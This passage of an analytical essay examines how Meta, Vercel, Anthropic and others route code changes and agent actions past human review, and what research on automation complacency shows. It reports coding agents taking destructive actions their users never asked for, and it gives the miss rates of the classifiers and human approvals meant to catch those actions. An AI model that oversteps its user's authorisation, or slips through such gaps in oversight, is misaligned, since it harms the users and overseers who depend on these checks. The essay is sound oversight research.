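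RACER, Meta's unattended coding agent, has the most detailed rules. Each of its runbooks, or prepared prompts, needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and enough merged changes to judge by. Meta can therefore treat two runbooks differently even if they make identical edits. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that RACER does not change the test infrastructure unsupervised.

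Eligibility rules then require a person to review any change to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or to code that already needs extra reviews. To be eligible, human authors must hold an eligible job or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and an on-call rotation must cover their work. RADAR also checks their changes against lists of forbidden phrases and files.

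The third stage checks the Diff Risk Score, a model's prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta expresses the score as a percentile, so a threshold of P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk.

| Source of the change | Changes that pass the risk score |
|---|---|
| A person | Safest 5%, by default |
| An AI tool without an established record | Safest 20% |
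| A RACER runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |
| A codemod with fixed rules | All; no score needed |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One effectively switched off the score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe or risky category. Removing dead code, adding tests and tidying formatting count as safe, while logic errors, security holes and large structural changes count as risky. The model can approve a change only if every edit is in a safe category and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. The paper does not report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty, so the threshold is hard to interpret.

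The automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. An automated change that passes every check then waits for a set period, during which a person can veto it. Daily caps, from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, limit how much one faulty runbook can merge before somebody notices.

A human author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. A change that passes a stricter check, whose criteria Meta does not disclose, can skip the later review. The author can always choose to wait for a person to review the change before merging it.

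### Why the AI thresholds are looser

Meta lets through half of a trusted runbook's changes but only a twentieth of an engineer's. Adams and colleagues say only that the two kinds of change differ in risk and volume, but the eligibility rules suggest why. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so Meta can judge it by its record, and engineers can cap it or switch it off. An engineer's next change could be of any kind, so Meta has to rely more on the risk score for human authors, while for runbooks the score adds to what Meta already knows.

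The looser thresholds apply to changes that automated tools submit, not to all AI-written code. An engineer who has an agent write a new feature and submits it personally appears to fall under the 5% rule, although AI assistance blurs the line between the two categories, according to the paper. The payment-service change from the earlier example would face that stricter threshold, but it would probably go to a colleague anyway because it alters how a critical service behaves.

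A clean record is also weaker evidence if something the runbook depends on changes. For example, if Meta replaces the language model that RACER uses, the record from the previous 60 days covers only the old model's work.

### What the results can show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%), reaching 25,000 reviews a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

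These ratios do not prove that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to fail. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the risk score at Meta, suggests how much selection alone can achieve. It ranked 181,052 changes by predicted risk. With the statistical model then in use, the safer half contained 15.4% of the changes that caused incidents. With the best language model, it contained 11.5%. The safer half's incident rate was therefore between about one eighth and one fifth of the riskier half's, although Meta's usual process required people to review both halves.

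RADAR adds several more filters, and many of the changes it merges are chores such as deleting dead code. Meta reported that these changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the normal rate. If the rate would have been one hundredth with human review, then dropping review doubled the number of incidents they caused.

The denominator of these ratios also includes the 38% of changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. If none of those changes counted as reverts or incidents, and the comparison rates are per merged change, RADAR's merged changes had about half the normal revert rate (0.54) and one thirty-first of the normal incident rate. Both rates are still low, but the reduction in reverts is much less impressive.

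A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote's wording is ambiguous. Meta built the system and made this judgement in hindsight, and the paper does not give the number of incidents.

Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and concluded that this did not reduce safety. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but the paper gives no earlier rate for comparison. The ratios of one third and one fiftieth cover all 535,290 changes, so they cannot show whether failures became more common after Meta relaxed the threshold.

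Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. Selection also affects the comparison, because easy changes probably close sooner whoever reviews them.

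### A fairer comparison

A better test compares low-risk changes that skipped review with low-risk changes that people reviewed. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed (0.39%).

This comparison removes much of the selection problem, but the sample is small. Vercel's upper bound for the revert rate without review is 0.6%, so skipping review could still have raised the rate by half, from 0.4%. Detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% would take roughly 6,000 changes in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. RADAR reviews more changes than that in a day, so Meta could randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the revert rates.

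Testing for a difference in production incidents would be much harder. In the data Abreu and colleagues used, 0.17% of changes caused an incident. At one fiftieth of that rate, a trial would need around 700,000 changes in each group to detect a doubling of the incident rate, more than twice the number RADAR has merged in total.

The selection problem also arises at Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves more than 19% of the company's changes without a human reviewer. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* adds that Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, a tenfold gap that could arise because people kept the difficult work. Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that every past outage came from a change that a person had approved, which was bound to be true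 if people used to approve every change.

### Catching 60% by flagging 10%

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 100,000 changes would cause an incident, reviewers would receive 10,000 flagged changes, including 60 of those 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10,000 | 90,000 |
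| Incident-causing changes | 60 | 40 |
| Rate | 0.60% | 0.044% |
| Changes per incident-causing change | 167 | 2,250 |

The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to be faulty as the rest (0.60% against 0.0444%), so review time is much better spent on them. Yet 40 faulty changes pass without a flag, and a person may never see them. Of the 10,000 flagged changes, 9,940 are harmless. Reviewers may also miss faults in the changes that are flagged. If they catch half of the 60 faulty ones, 70 of the original 100 still get through.

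The 60% is an illustration, and the results that Abreu and colleagues measured on changes from July to October 2023 were lower:

| Share of changes flagged | Caught by the statistical model then in use | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The flagged tenth of changes contained 42.3% of those that caused incidents, so a flagged change was about 6.6 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Meta may have improved the model since then, but these results explain why RADAR does not rely on the score alone. The half of the changes that the model scored as safest still contained about 35 of the 305 that caused incidents.

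### More review for the riskiest changes

Organisations can use the same score to add human attention as well as remove it. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, ran a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes that the score placed in the riskiest 5% at Meta. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, the review tool assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and it warned authors who tried to merge without addressing the risk. Authors could clear the warning by getting an expert's approval or adding a way to switch the change off safely, or they could give a reason and merge anyway.

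Authors in the second group abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. Reviewers did not reject significantly more changes, perhaps because authors withdrew changes in response to the comments.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the RADAR ratios, but the trial did not measure incidents. A lower final score is ambiguous, because authors who want to clear a warning may learn to lower the model's score without making the code safer. The time reviewers spent actively looking at each change rose by only 0.97%, so the extra reviewer added little reading.

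Engineers complained that the tool often picked the wrong person. A second trial tested a new way of choosing reviewers, which favoured people who had recently discussed the relevant code with the author. These reviewers commented about 10% more and accepted about 8% more changes than those chosen by the old method, but the share of changes ending below the risk threshold did not differ significantly.

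Sending a high-risk change to a person does not guarantee that the person will catch the problem. The only rollback linked to an incident during Vercel's experiment involved a change that the classifier had correctly marked as high-risk and that a person had reviewed, approved and merged.

### Rules that do not predict risk

Many organisations route changes by simpler rules. One is sign-off by senior staff, which companies sometimes introduce after an incident. Meta uses a version of this during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it holds back changes because traffic is high and few engineers are at work. If the risk score blocks a change that cannot wait, the author can cite one of a set of standard reasons, and managers decide whether the change is urgent enough to justify the risk. They can do this without reading the code. Sign-off makes somebody senior accountable, but it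 works as review only if that person has the time and knowledge to examine the change.

Code owners are people whose approval a project requires for changes to particular files. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams that use its AI reviewer to also require a code owner's approval. GitHub lets administrators do the reverse, by listing the files for which AI approval is enough. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approvals are off by default but can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. If somebody edits the change afterwards, Copilot's approval lapses, as a person's would.

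Meta tried routing by file before it built the risk score. Experts chose which parts of the codebase to freeze, but Abreu and colleagues found that the lists reflected the experts' perception of risk, needed constant updating and were imprecise. For example, a change that only edits a comment is harmless even in a dangerous file. However, anyone can read file rules and predict which changes they will catch. In the payment example, a rule that a person must approve every change to the configuration file would have sent the two-second waiting time to its owner, however low a model rated the risk.

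An organisation can require human review of changes to security-sensitive files. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic sorts its codebase into tiers by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some whole codebases require strict human approval. For other code, several AI reviewers with narrow tasks examine each change, and people later check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which it can comment on changes but a person must approve them.

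Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when the company launched its AI reviewer in March 2026, said that approving changes was "still a human call". Clinton estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.

Some projects route changes by who wrote them. PyTorch's GreenLight system now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes it as an open-source take on RADAR. Changes from strangers pose a different problem. At Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, the number of open changes rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026)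 writes that he used to feel he owed every contributor a review, because writing a change took real effort. He now tries to match his effort to the author's. This protects a volunteer's time, but the author's effort is only a rough guide to risk. A careless change to an important file may need the most scrutiny, if the project wants the change at all.

### Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

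The rules above apply to finished changes. An agent's commands take effect as it works, so some tools sort them by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels. Actions that only read information go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions go to auto mode's AI classifier, which allows a destructive or irreversible one only if the user has clearly authorised it.

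This approach depends less on predicting whether the agent has made a mistake. Deleting shared data deserves a check even if the agent is almost certainly right, because the data may be impossible to restore. If the risk score were based only on the probability of failure, the deletion would go ahead without a check.

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

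Combining the two kinds of routing can leave some changes unreviewed. In the payment example, the agent's edit to the waiting time was inside the project, so auto mode would allow it because somebody could review it later. If the organisation then lets the finished change skip review, nobody will check the edit. An organisation that uses both systems needs to check that neither system's exemptions rely on the other.

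### Does routing save attention for hard cases?

The argument for routing is that reviewers have limited time and should spend it where judgement matters most. Suppose a team can spend three minutes on each of 100,000 changes, or thirty minutes on each of the 10,000 flagged ones. If the flagged changes contain 60% of the faults, as in the illustration, routing catches more faults when a thirty-minute review is more than 1.67 times as likely to find a fault as a three-minute one (100 ÷ 60). That seems achievable with ten times the reading time. With the measured figure of 42.3%, the longer review would need to be about 2.4 times as effective, which is less certain.

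The calculation assumes that reviewers spend the time saved on the hard cases. Adams and colleagues hope that they do, but do not report whether reviewers spent longer on the changes that RADAR left to them. A company could just as easily use the time to write more code.

A more serious objection is that the score is based on past failures. Abreu and colleagues' statistical version uses a file's history of incidents, the number of changes its author has merged and whether the author created the file. These predictors made sense when the author wrote the code. If an experienced engineer submits an agent's work, the engineer's record may make the change look safer than it is. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse as development practices change, and will need retraining.

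A model trained on incidents also misses some risks, because incidents come from faults that got past reviewers. If reviewers reliably caught a certain kind of fault, it caused few incidents, so the model will rate changes of that kind as safe. But those changes were safe because people reviewed them, and they lose that protection if review is removed. Meta's rule that a runbook must have a low human rejection rate partly addresses this, because rejections reveal faults that never became incidents.

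Amazon's Prime Video avoids some of these problems by using a model that scores only the content of each change. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Prime Video's services change so often that historical data go stale. On data from 2024, the model flagged 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. But it learned to recognise dangerous changes from earlier failures, so it could miss a new type of fault.

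Coverage also varies by type of change. Meta (2025) says that code changes cause more of its incidents than any other source. It says configuration changes are another large category, but its risk models for them are at an earlier stage. Paraspatki and colleagues left configuration changes out of their first trial, and the faulty line in the payment example was of this type.

Organisations can look for risky changes that the score misses by having people review a random sample of those it rates as safe. Anthropic's sample does some of this, but it is weighted by estimated risk, so people are least likely to see the changes rated safest. In the 10% illustration, a reviewer would have to read an average of 2,250 unflagged changes to find one that would cause an incident, so even a good sample would uncover new problems slowly.

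The other objection is that reviewers lose the easy cases they learn from. Osmani notes that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. Houck says junior engineers learned from review how experienced colleagues think. Bainbridge warned earlier that taking away an operator's easy tasks can make the hard ones harder. Likewise, a reviewer who sees only the riskiest 5% of changes may lack the background to judge them.

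How much shared knowledge a team loses when people review fewer changes depends on which changes they stop seeing. Reviewers learn very little from the thousandth deletion of dead code, but a small, well-made change to a payment service may teach a newcomer a lot. Adams and colleagues say that a network analysis found a favourable trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge so far, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. They do not publish the analysis, and they expect the balance may shift as RADAR handles more of the code.

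## Do people stop checking carefully?

Sending a change or a command to a person helps only if the person checks it. Psychologists describe automation complacency, in which people check a usually reliable system less, and automation bias, in which they favour an automated system's output over evidence that contradicts it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a reviewer overlooks a fault because all the tests passed. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the system, as when an engineer accepts an AI reviewer's suggested fix and breaks code that worked.

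### Complacency and rare faults

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated system for their attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. If these results carry over to software, a company can't solve the problem just by choosing experienced engineers, telling them to read carefully or asking for a second approval.

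Permission prompts fit the conditions for complacency well because they usually interrupt someone who is doing something else. Code review fits them less well. A reviewer who sets aside half an hour for one change has nothing competing for their attention, though a reviewer with a long queue and their own deadline has to divide it.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones, whether or not a machine is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of searches containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but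 only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it has proved hard to reduce.

This research matches code review more closely than the vigilance experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in vigilance experiments soon vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A code change also stays in view. Serious faults in code are rare as well. In the Meta data that Abreu and colleagues used, 0.17% of changes caused an incident, which is close to the frequency of the items that players usually missed. However, working out what code does is different from searching a picture for a shape. Reviewers also find many smaller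 problems, so they seldom go long without anything to report.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found, however, that many of the misses in its experiments were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. A code reviewer who approves a change too quickly can often withdraw the approval before the merge, but someone who allows a command too quickly usually can't take it back, because the agent runs it at once. Rare dangers should therefore be a bigger problem for permission prompts than for code review.

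### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably harmless. The rate isn't enough to determine whether people check carefully, because it doesn't show which commands they refused.

Suppose that two groups of engineers each answer 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are for dangerous commands. Both groups refuse 300 prompts.

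| | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused (of 100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless commands refused (of 9,900) | 205 | 295 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 5% |

Both groups refuse some harmless commands because they want the agent to do something else, but the careless group stops only five dangerous commands. Nobody could distinguish the groups by their approval rates.

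If *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous ones that people refuse and *f* the share of harmless ones they refuse, then:

refusal rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

If people refuse 3% of commands and 1% of commands are dangerous, they could be catching anywhere from none to all of the dangerous ones. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people let dangerous commands through unless more than 3% of commands are dangerous. If 10% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, 300 refusals could stop at most 30% of those 1,000. To measure detection, researchers need to know in advance which commands people should refuse, and the simplest way is to plant a dangerous one.

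### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

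The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937). The published figures also show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

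People added very little to the automated check. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Perhaps the same commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful.

Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of those that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's detection rate did not change. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about that often, they were barely better than chance at telling a dangerous command from a harmless one after 50 prompts.

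The decline looks like complacency, since every earlier prompt was presumably harmless, but tiredness could produce the same pattern. Separating the two would require a group of testers who saw several dangerous commands early on. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose when to make the substitution, which matters because if testers reached 50 prompts by clicking quickly, the late group would contain more careless people from the start.

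With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved as engineers do at work. They were in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so some may reasonably have assumed that a deletion there would do no damage. But people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual.

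Anthropic was also using the result to justify auto mode. The commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the classifier is designed to block, and it missed 11% of them, compared with 17% in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases. Someone who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped during the experiment.

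Even so, 13.6% would be reassuring only if these weaknesses were very large. Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes infrastructure makes sense only if people check much more carefully there than the testers did.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

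This comparison covers real projects, but it supports the experiment only weakly. It leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, for example, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 7.2 in auto mode, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

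### From commands to code

Both results are about approving actions, so neither gives a detection rate for code review, where people have more time and can run the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment comes closer. Its programmers fixed the hidden fault in 39% of the tasks that had one. That is well above 13.6%, but the programmers had to understand and repair a fault, whereas the testers only had to refuse a command. The programmers were also working with the agent themselves, so their results may not apply to a colleague who sees only the finished change.

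Many people do not read all the code they get from an AI. In the survey behind *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The share was between 10% and 13% among people with up to seven years' experience, and at least 50% among those with eight or more. Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported such bugs more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

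These answers don't show that careless reading caused the bugs. People who use AI for more of their work have more chances to skim code and to find bugs in it. Running unread code on a test machine can also be a sensible first check. The figures would be more worrying if they described code that people were about to merge.

Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily help people find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase, and they saved no time. The AI comments drew the developers' attention to the points raised in them. This resembles an error of omission, in which people look less closely at whatever the system did not mention.

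### Does it matter who reviewers think wrote the code?

If people trust AI too much, they might check code less carefully when it is labeled as AI-written. Several experiments have tested this by changing the label but not the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a large study by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically detectable effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

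*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) similarly reports that disclosing AI use did not bias reviewers' ratings, although the author's seniority did. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code was attributed to a junior or a principal engineer, and whether that engineer had supposedly used AI. If reviewers are more lenient with senior people, they could also be more lenient with agent-written code that a senior developer submits under their own name.

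Eye-tracking can show what reviewers do before they reach a decision. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People wrote all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed other participants the same passages without the label.

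Participants looked longer at the labelled code. They spent about five extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds on a more complex 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. For very short passages the label made almost no difference. It also had no detectable effect on how far participants' eyes jumped between points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, so participants seem to have read labelled code for longer but no more closely, although several had said they reviewed it more thoroughly.

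The extra time may have little to do with distrust of AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. The label and the code beneath it were also highlighted, which would attract attention whatever the label said. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic but did not measure how many of them participants found, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra time helped.

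Other experiments found that people judged AI more harshly. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), participants saw four real security flaws in Java programs, each with two repairs written by different language models. Both repairs passed the relevant tests. After participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, and let them change their choice. The analysis covers 372 decisions by 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

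| Supposed author of the chosen repair | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| An AI | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

The students were about three times as likely to abandon a repair when they believed an AI had written it. The professionals showed no such bias, but 28 decisions in each condition are too few to rule out one as large as the students'. Participants did not mention who had written the repair in 73% of their final explanations. Those who switched may have been prejudiced rather than careful, because the code had not changed.

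Two smaller laboratory studies also found that people treated code differently when they believed a machine had written it. In a study by Huang and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they thought a machine, in this case an older kind of automated repair tool, had written them. In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 students worked on AI-written code, and those who knew an AI had written it searched it more and did better at checking and repairing it.

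These experiments give no sign that an AI label makes people less careful. The label sometimes attracts extra attention or suspicion, but it made no clear difference in the large experiment that recorded whether people accepted faulty code.

### How reviewers decide whether to trust a change

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers what would make them trust a change. The respondents appear to be the same 239 people as in their paper on review costs. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

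| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they cannot verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve anyway and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
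| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Reviewers say they run or inspect tests more often for AI-written code but are less willing to approve it based on those tests. These answers are consistent because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without covering the case that matters. About 61% said they needed more evidence for AI-written changes, 28% said about the same amount, and 11% said less.

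They also base their trust on different things depending on whether a human or an AI wrote the change. For human-written changes, 78% consider the author's track record. For AI-written ones, 58% consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32% consider the tool's reputation. More people consider the size of the change when an AI wrote it (58%) than when a human did (45%).

Experience makes little difference to how much people trust AI-written changes. Initial trust typically fell by one point on a five-point scale in every group, and neither years of development nor years of code review predicted who would trust these changes less. In their paper on review costs, Rahman and colleagues likewise found no link between review experience and how much more reluctant people were to accept an AI-written change without an explanation.

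The survey has two main weaknesses. The question about AI-written changes always came second, which may have encouraged respondents to state a contrast. Respondents were also describing their own habits, and Khojah and colleagues' study shows that people can believe they are reading more thoroughly when their eye movements do not change. The answers are good evidence of what reviewers think they should do, but weaker evidence of what they do when many changes are waiting for review.

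### Why generated code may be hard to check

Of the 225 people who answered an open-ended question about approving AI-written changes, 158 said it was harder than approving human-written ones. Their most common reason, which 41% gave, was that the AI had too little information about the project.

AI-written code usually looks orderly. About 29% of the 158 said it could look convincing while being wrong. Reviewers who treat untidy code as a sign of a careless author lose that warning when an agent can make any code tidy. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, 86% of participants said readability had strongly influenced their choices, and 82% said the same of comments in the code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming problem, some with AI-written comments and some without. The comments affected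 how much of the code people adopted, regardless of their expertise.

However, people consider more than how neat the code looks. Iannone and colleagues' participants cited security in 45% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 36%, and some chose the repair they found harder to read because its checks were stricter.

Reviewers also have difficulty questioning the author when an agent wrote the code. A person who wrote an odd line can usually explain it. An agent can give a reason on request, but the reviewer then has to check that too, and the person who prompted the agent may not know the answer. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said they would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that reviewers ask fewer questions about agent-written code. About 29%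 of survey respondents would pause a review because it was unclear who was responsible for an AI-written change, twice the share who would do so for a human-written change.

Reviewers can also be more suspicious of code that has no human author. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that strangely complex code written by a person probably had a reason, whereas the same code from an AI immediately stood out. Showing reviewers the prompt may partly make up for the missing author. Fourteen of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or to understand what the code was for. In the payment example, the engineer's prompt did not mention the waiting time, so a reviewer who compared the change with it would have had reason to ask about that line.

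The code and its tests may also share a mistake. In the payment example, the agent overlooked the possibility of a slow bank in both the code and the test. A passing test is therefore weaker evidence if it was written by the agent that wrote the code than if it was written by someone who understands the requirement independently.

Suppose a reviewer and a set of tests each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if the reviewer relies on the tests instead of reading the code, 20% do. Khojah and colleagues describe earlier research by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That is a poor strategy if the machine also wrote the tests.

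### The same standard may catch less

Reviewers generally seem to hold AI-written code to at least the same standard as other code. Twenty of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants said their criteria did not change. Rahman and colleagues' respondents used about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-written changes as in human-written ones (2.9 against 3.0 on average). They also stopped reviews for much the same technical reasons, such as weak tests or logic they couldn't follow. The longer reviews at firms that adopted coding agents also suggest that people have not generally stopped reading.

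But reviewers who apply the same standard will catch fewer faults if the code is harder to check. Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, regardless of the label. If an agent writes longer or more intricate changes, more faults could therefore get past a reviewer who is just as strict as before.

The experiments with labels also can't test complacency properly, because complacency develops over a long run of good results. Participants reviewed four files in Khojah and colleagues' experiment and judged four pairs of repairs in Iannone and colleagues' experiment. Neither group had spent months approving an agent's changes without seeing one fail. The permission-prompt experiment gave people a run of harmless items before the dangerous one, and their detection rate fell by more than two-thirds.

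A similar experiment on code review would have one group review five sound changes by an agent and another group review fifty, then give both groups a change with a planted fault. A third group would review fifty changes, many of them faulty, before seeing the same planted fault, to separate complacency from tiredness. If all three groups caught the planted fault equally often, the findings on permission prompts would probably not extend to code review.

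## Do people lose the skills that review and repair require?

A reviewer who reads every line can still approve a fault they don't know enough to recognise. To spot the danger in the payment service's two-second waiting time, a reviewer needs general skill, such as knowing what can happen when a program resends a request the bank has already received. They also need to know that shop's software, because the setting looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the live service and the test read the same file.

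People who worry that AI erodes the skills needed for review and repair make three separate claims. The first is that experienced engineers get worse at things they used to do well. The second is that newcomers never acquire the skills. The third is that engineers, however skilled, stop knowing the particular code they are responsible for.

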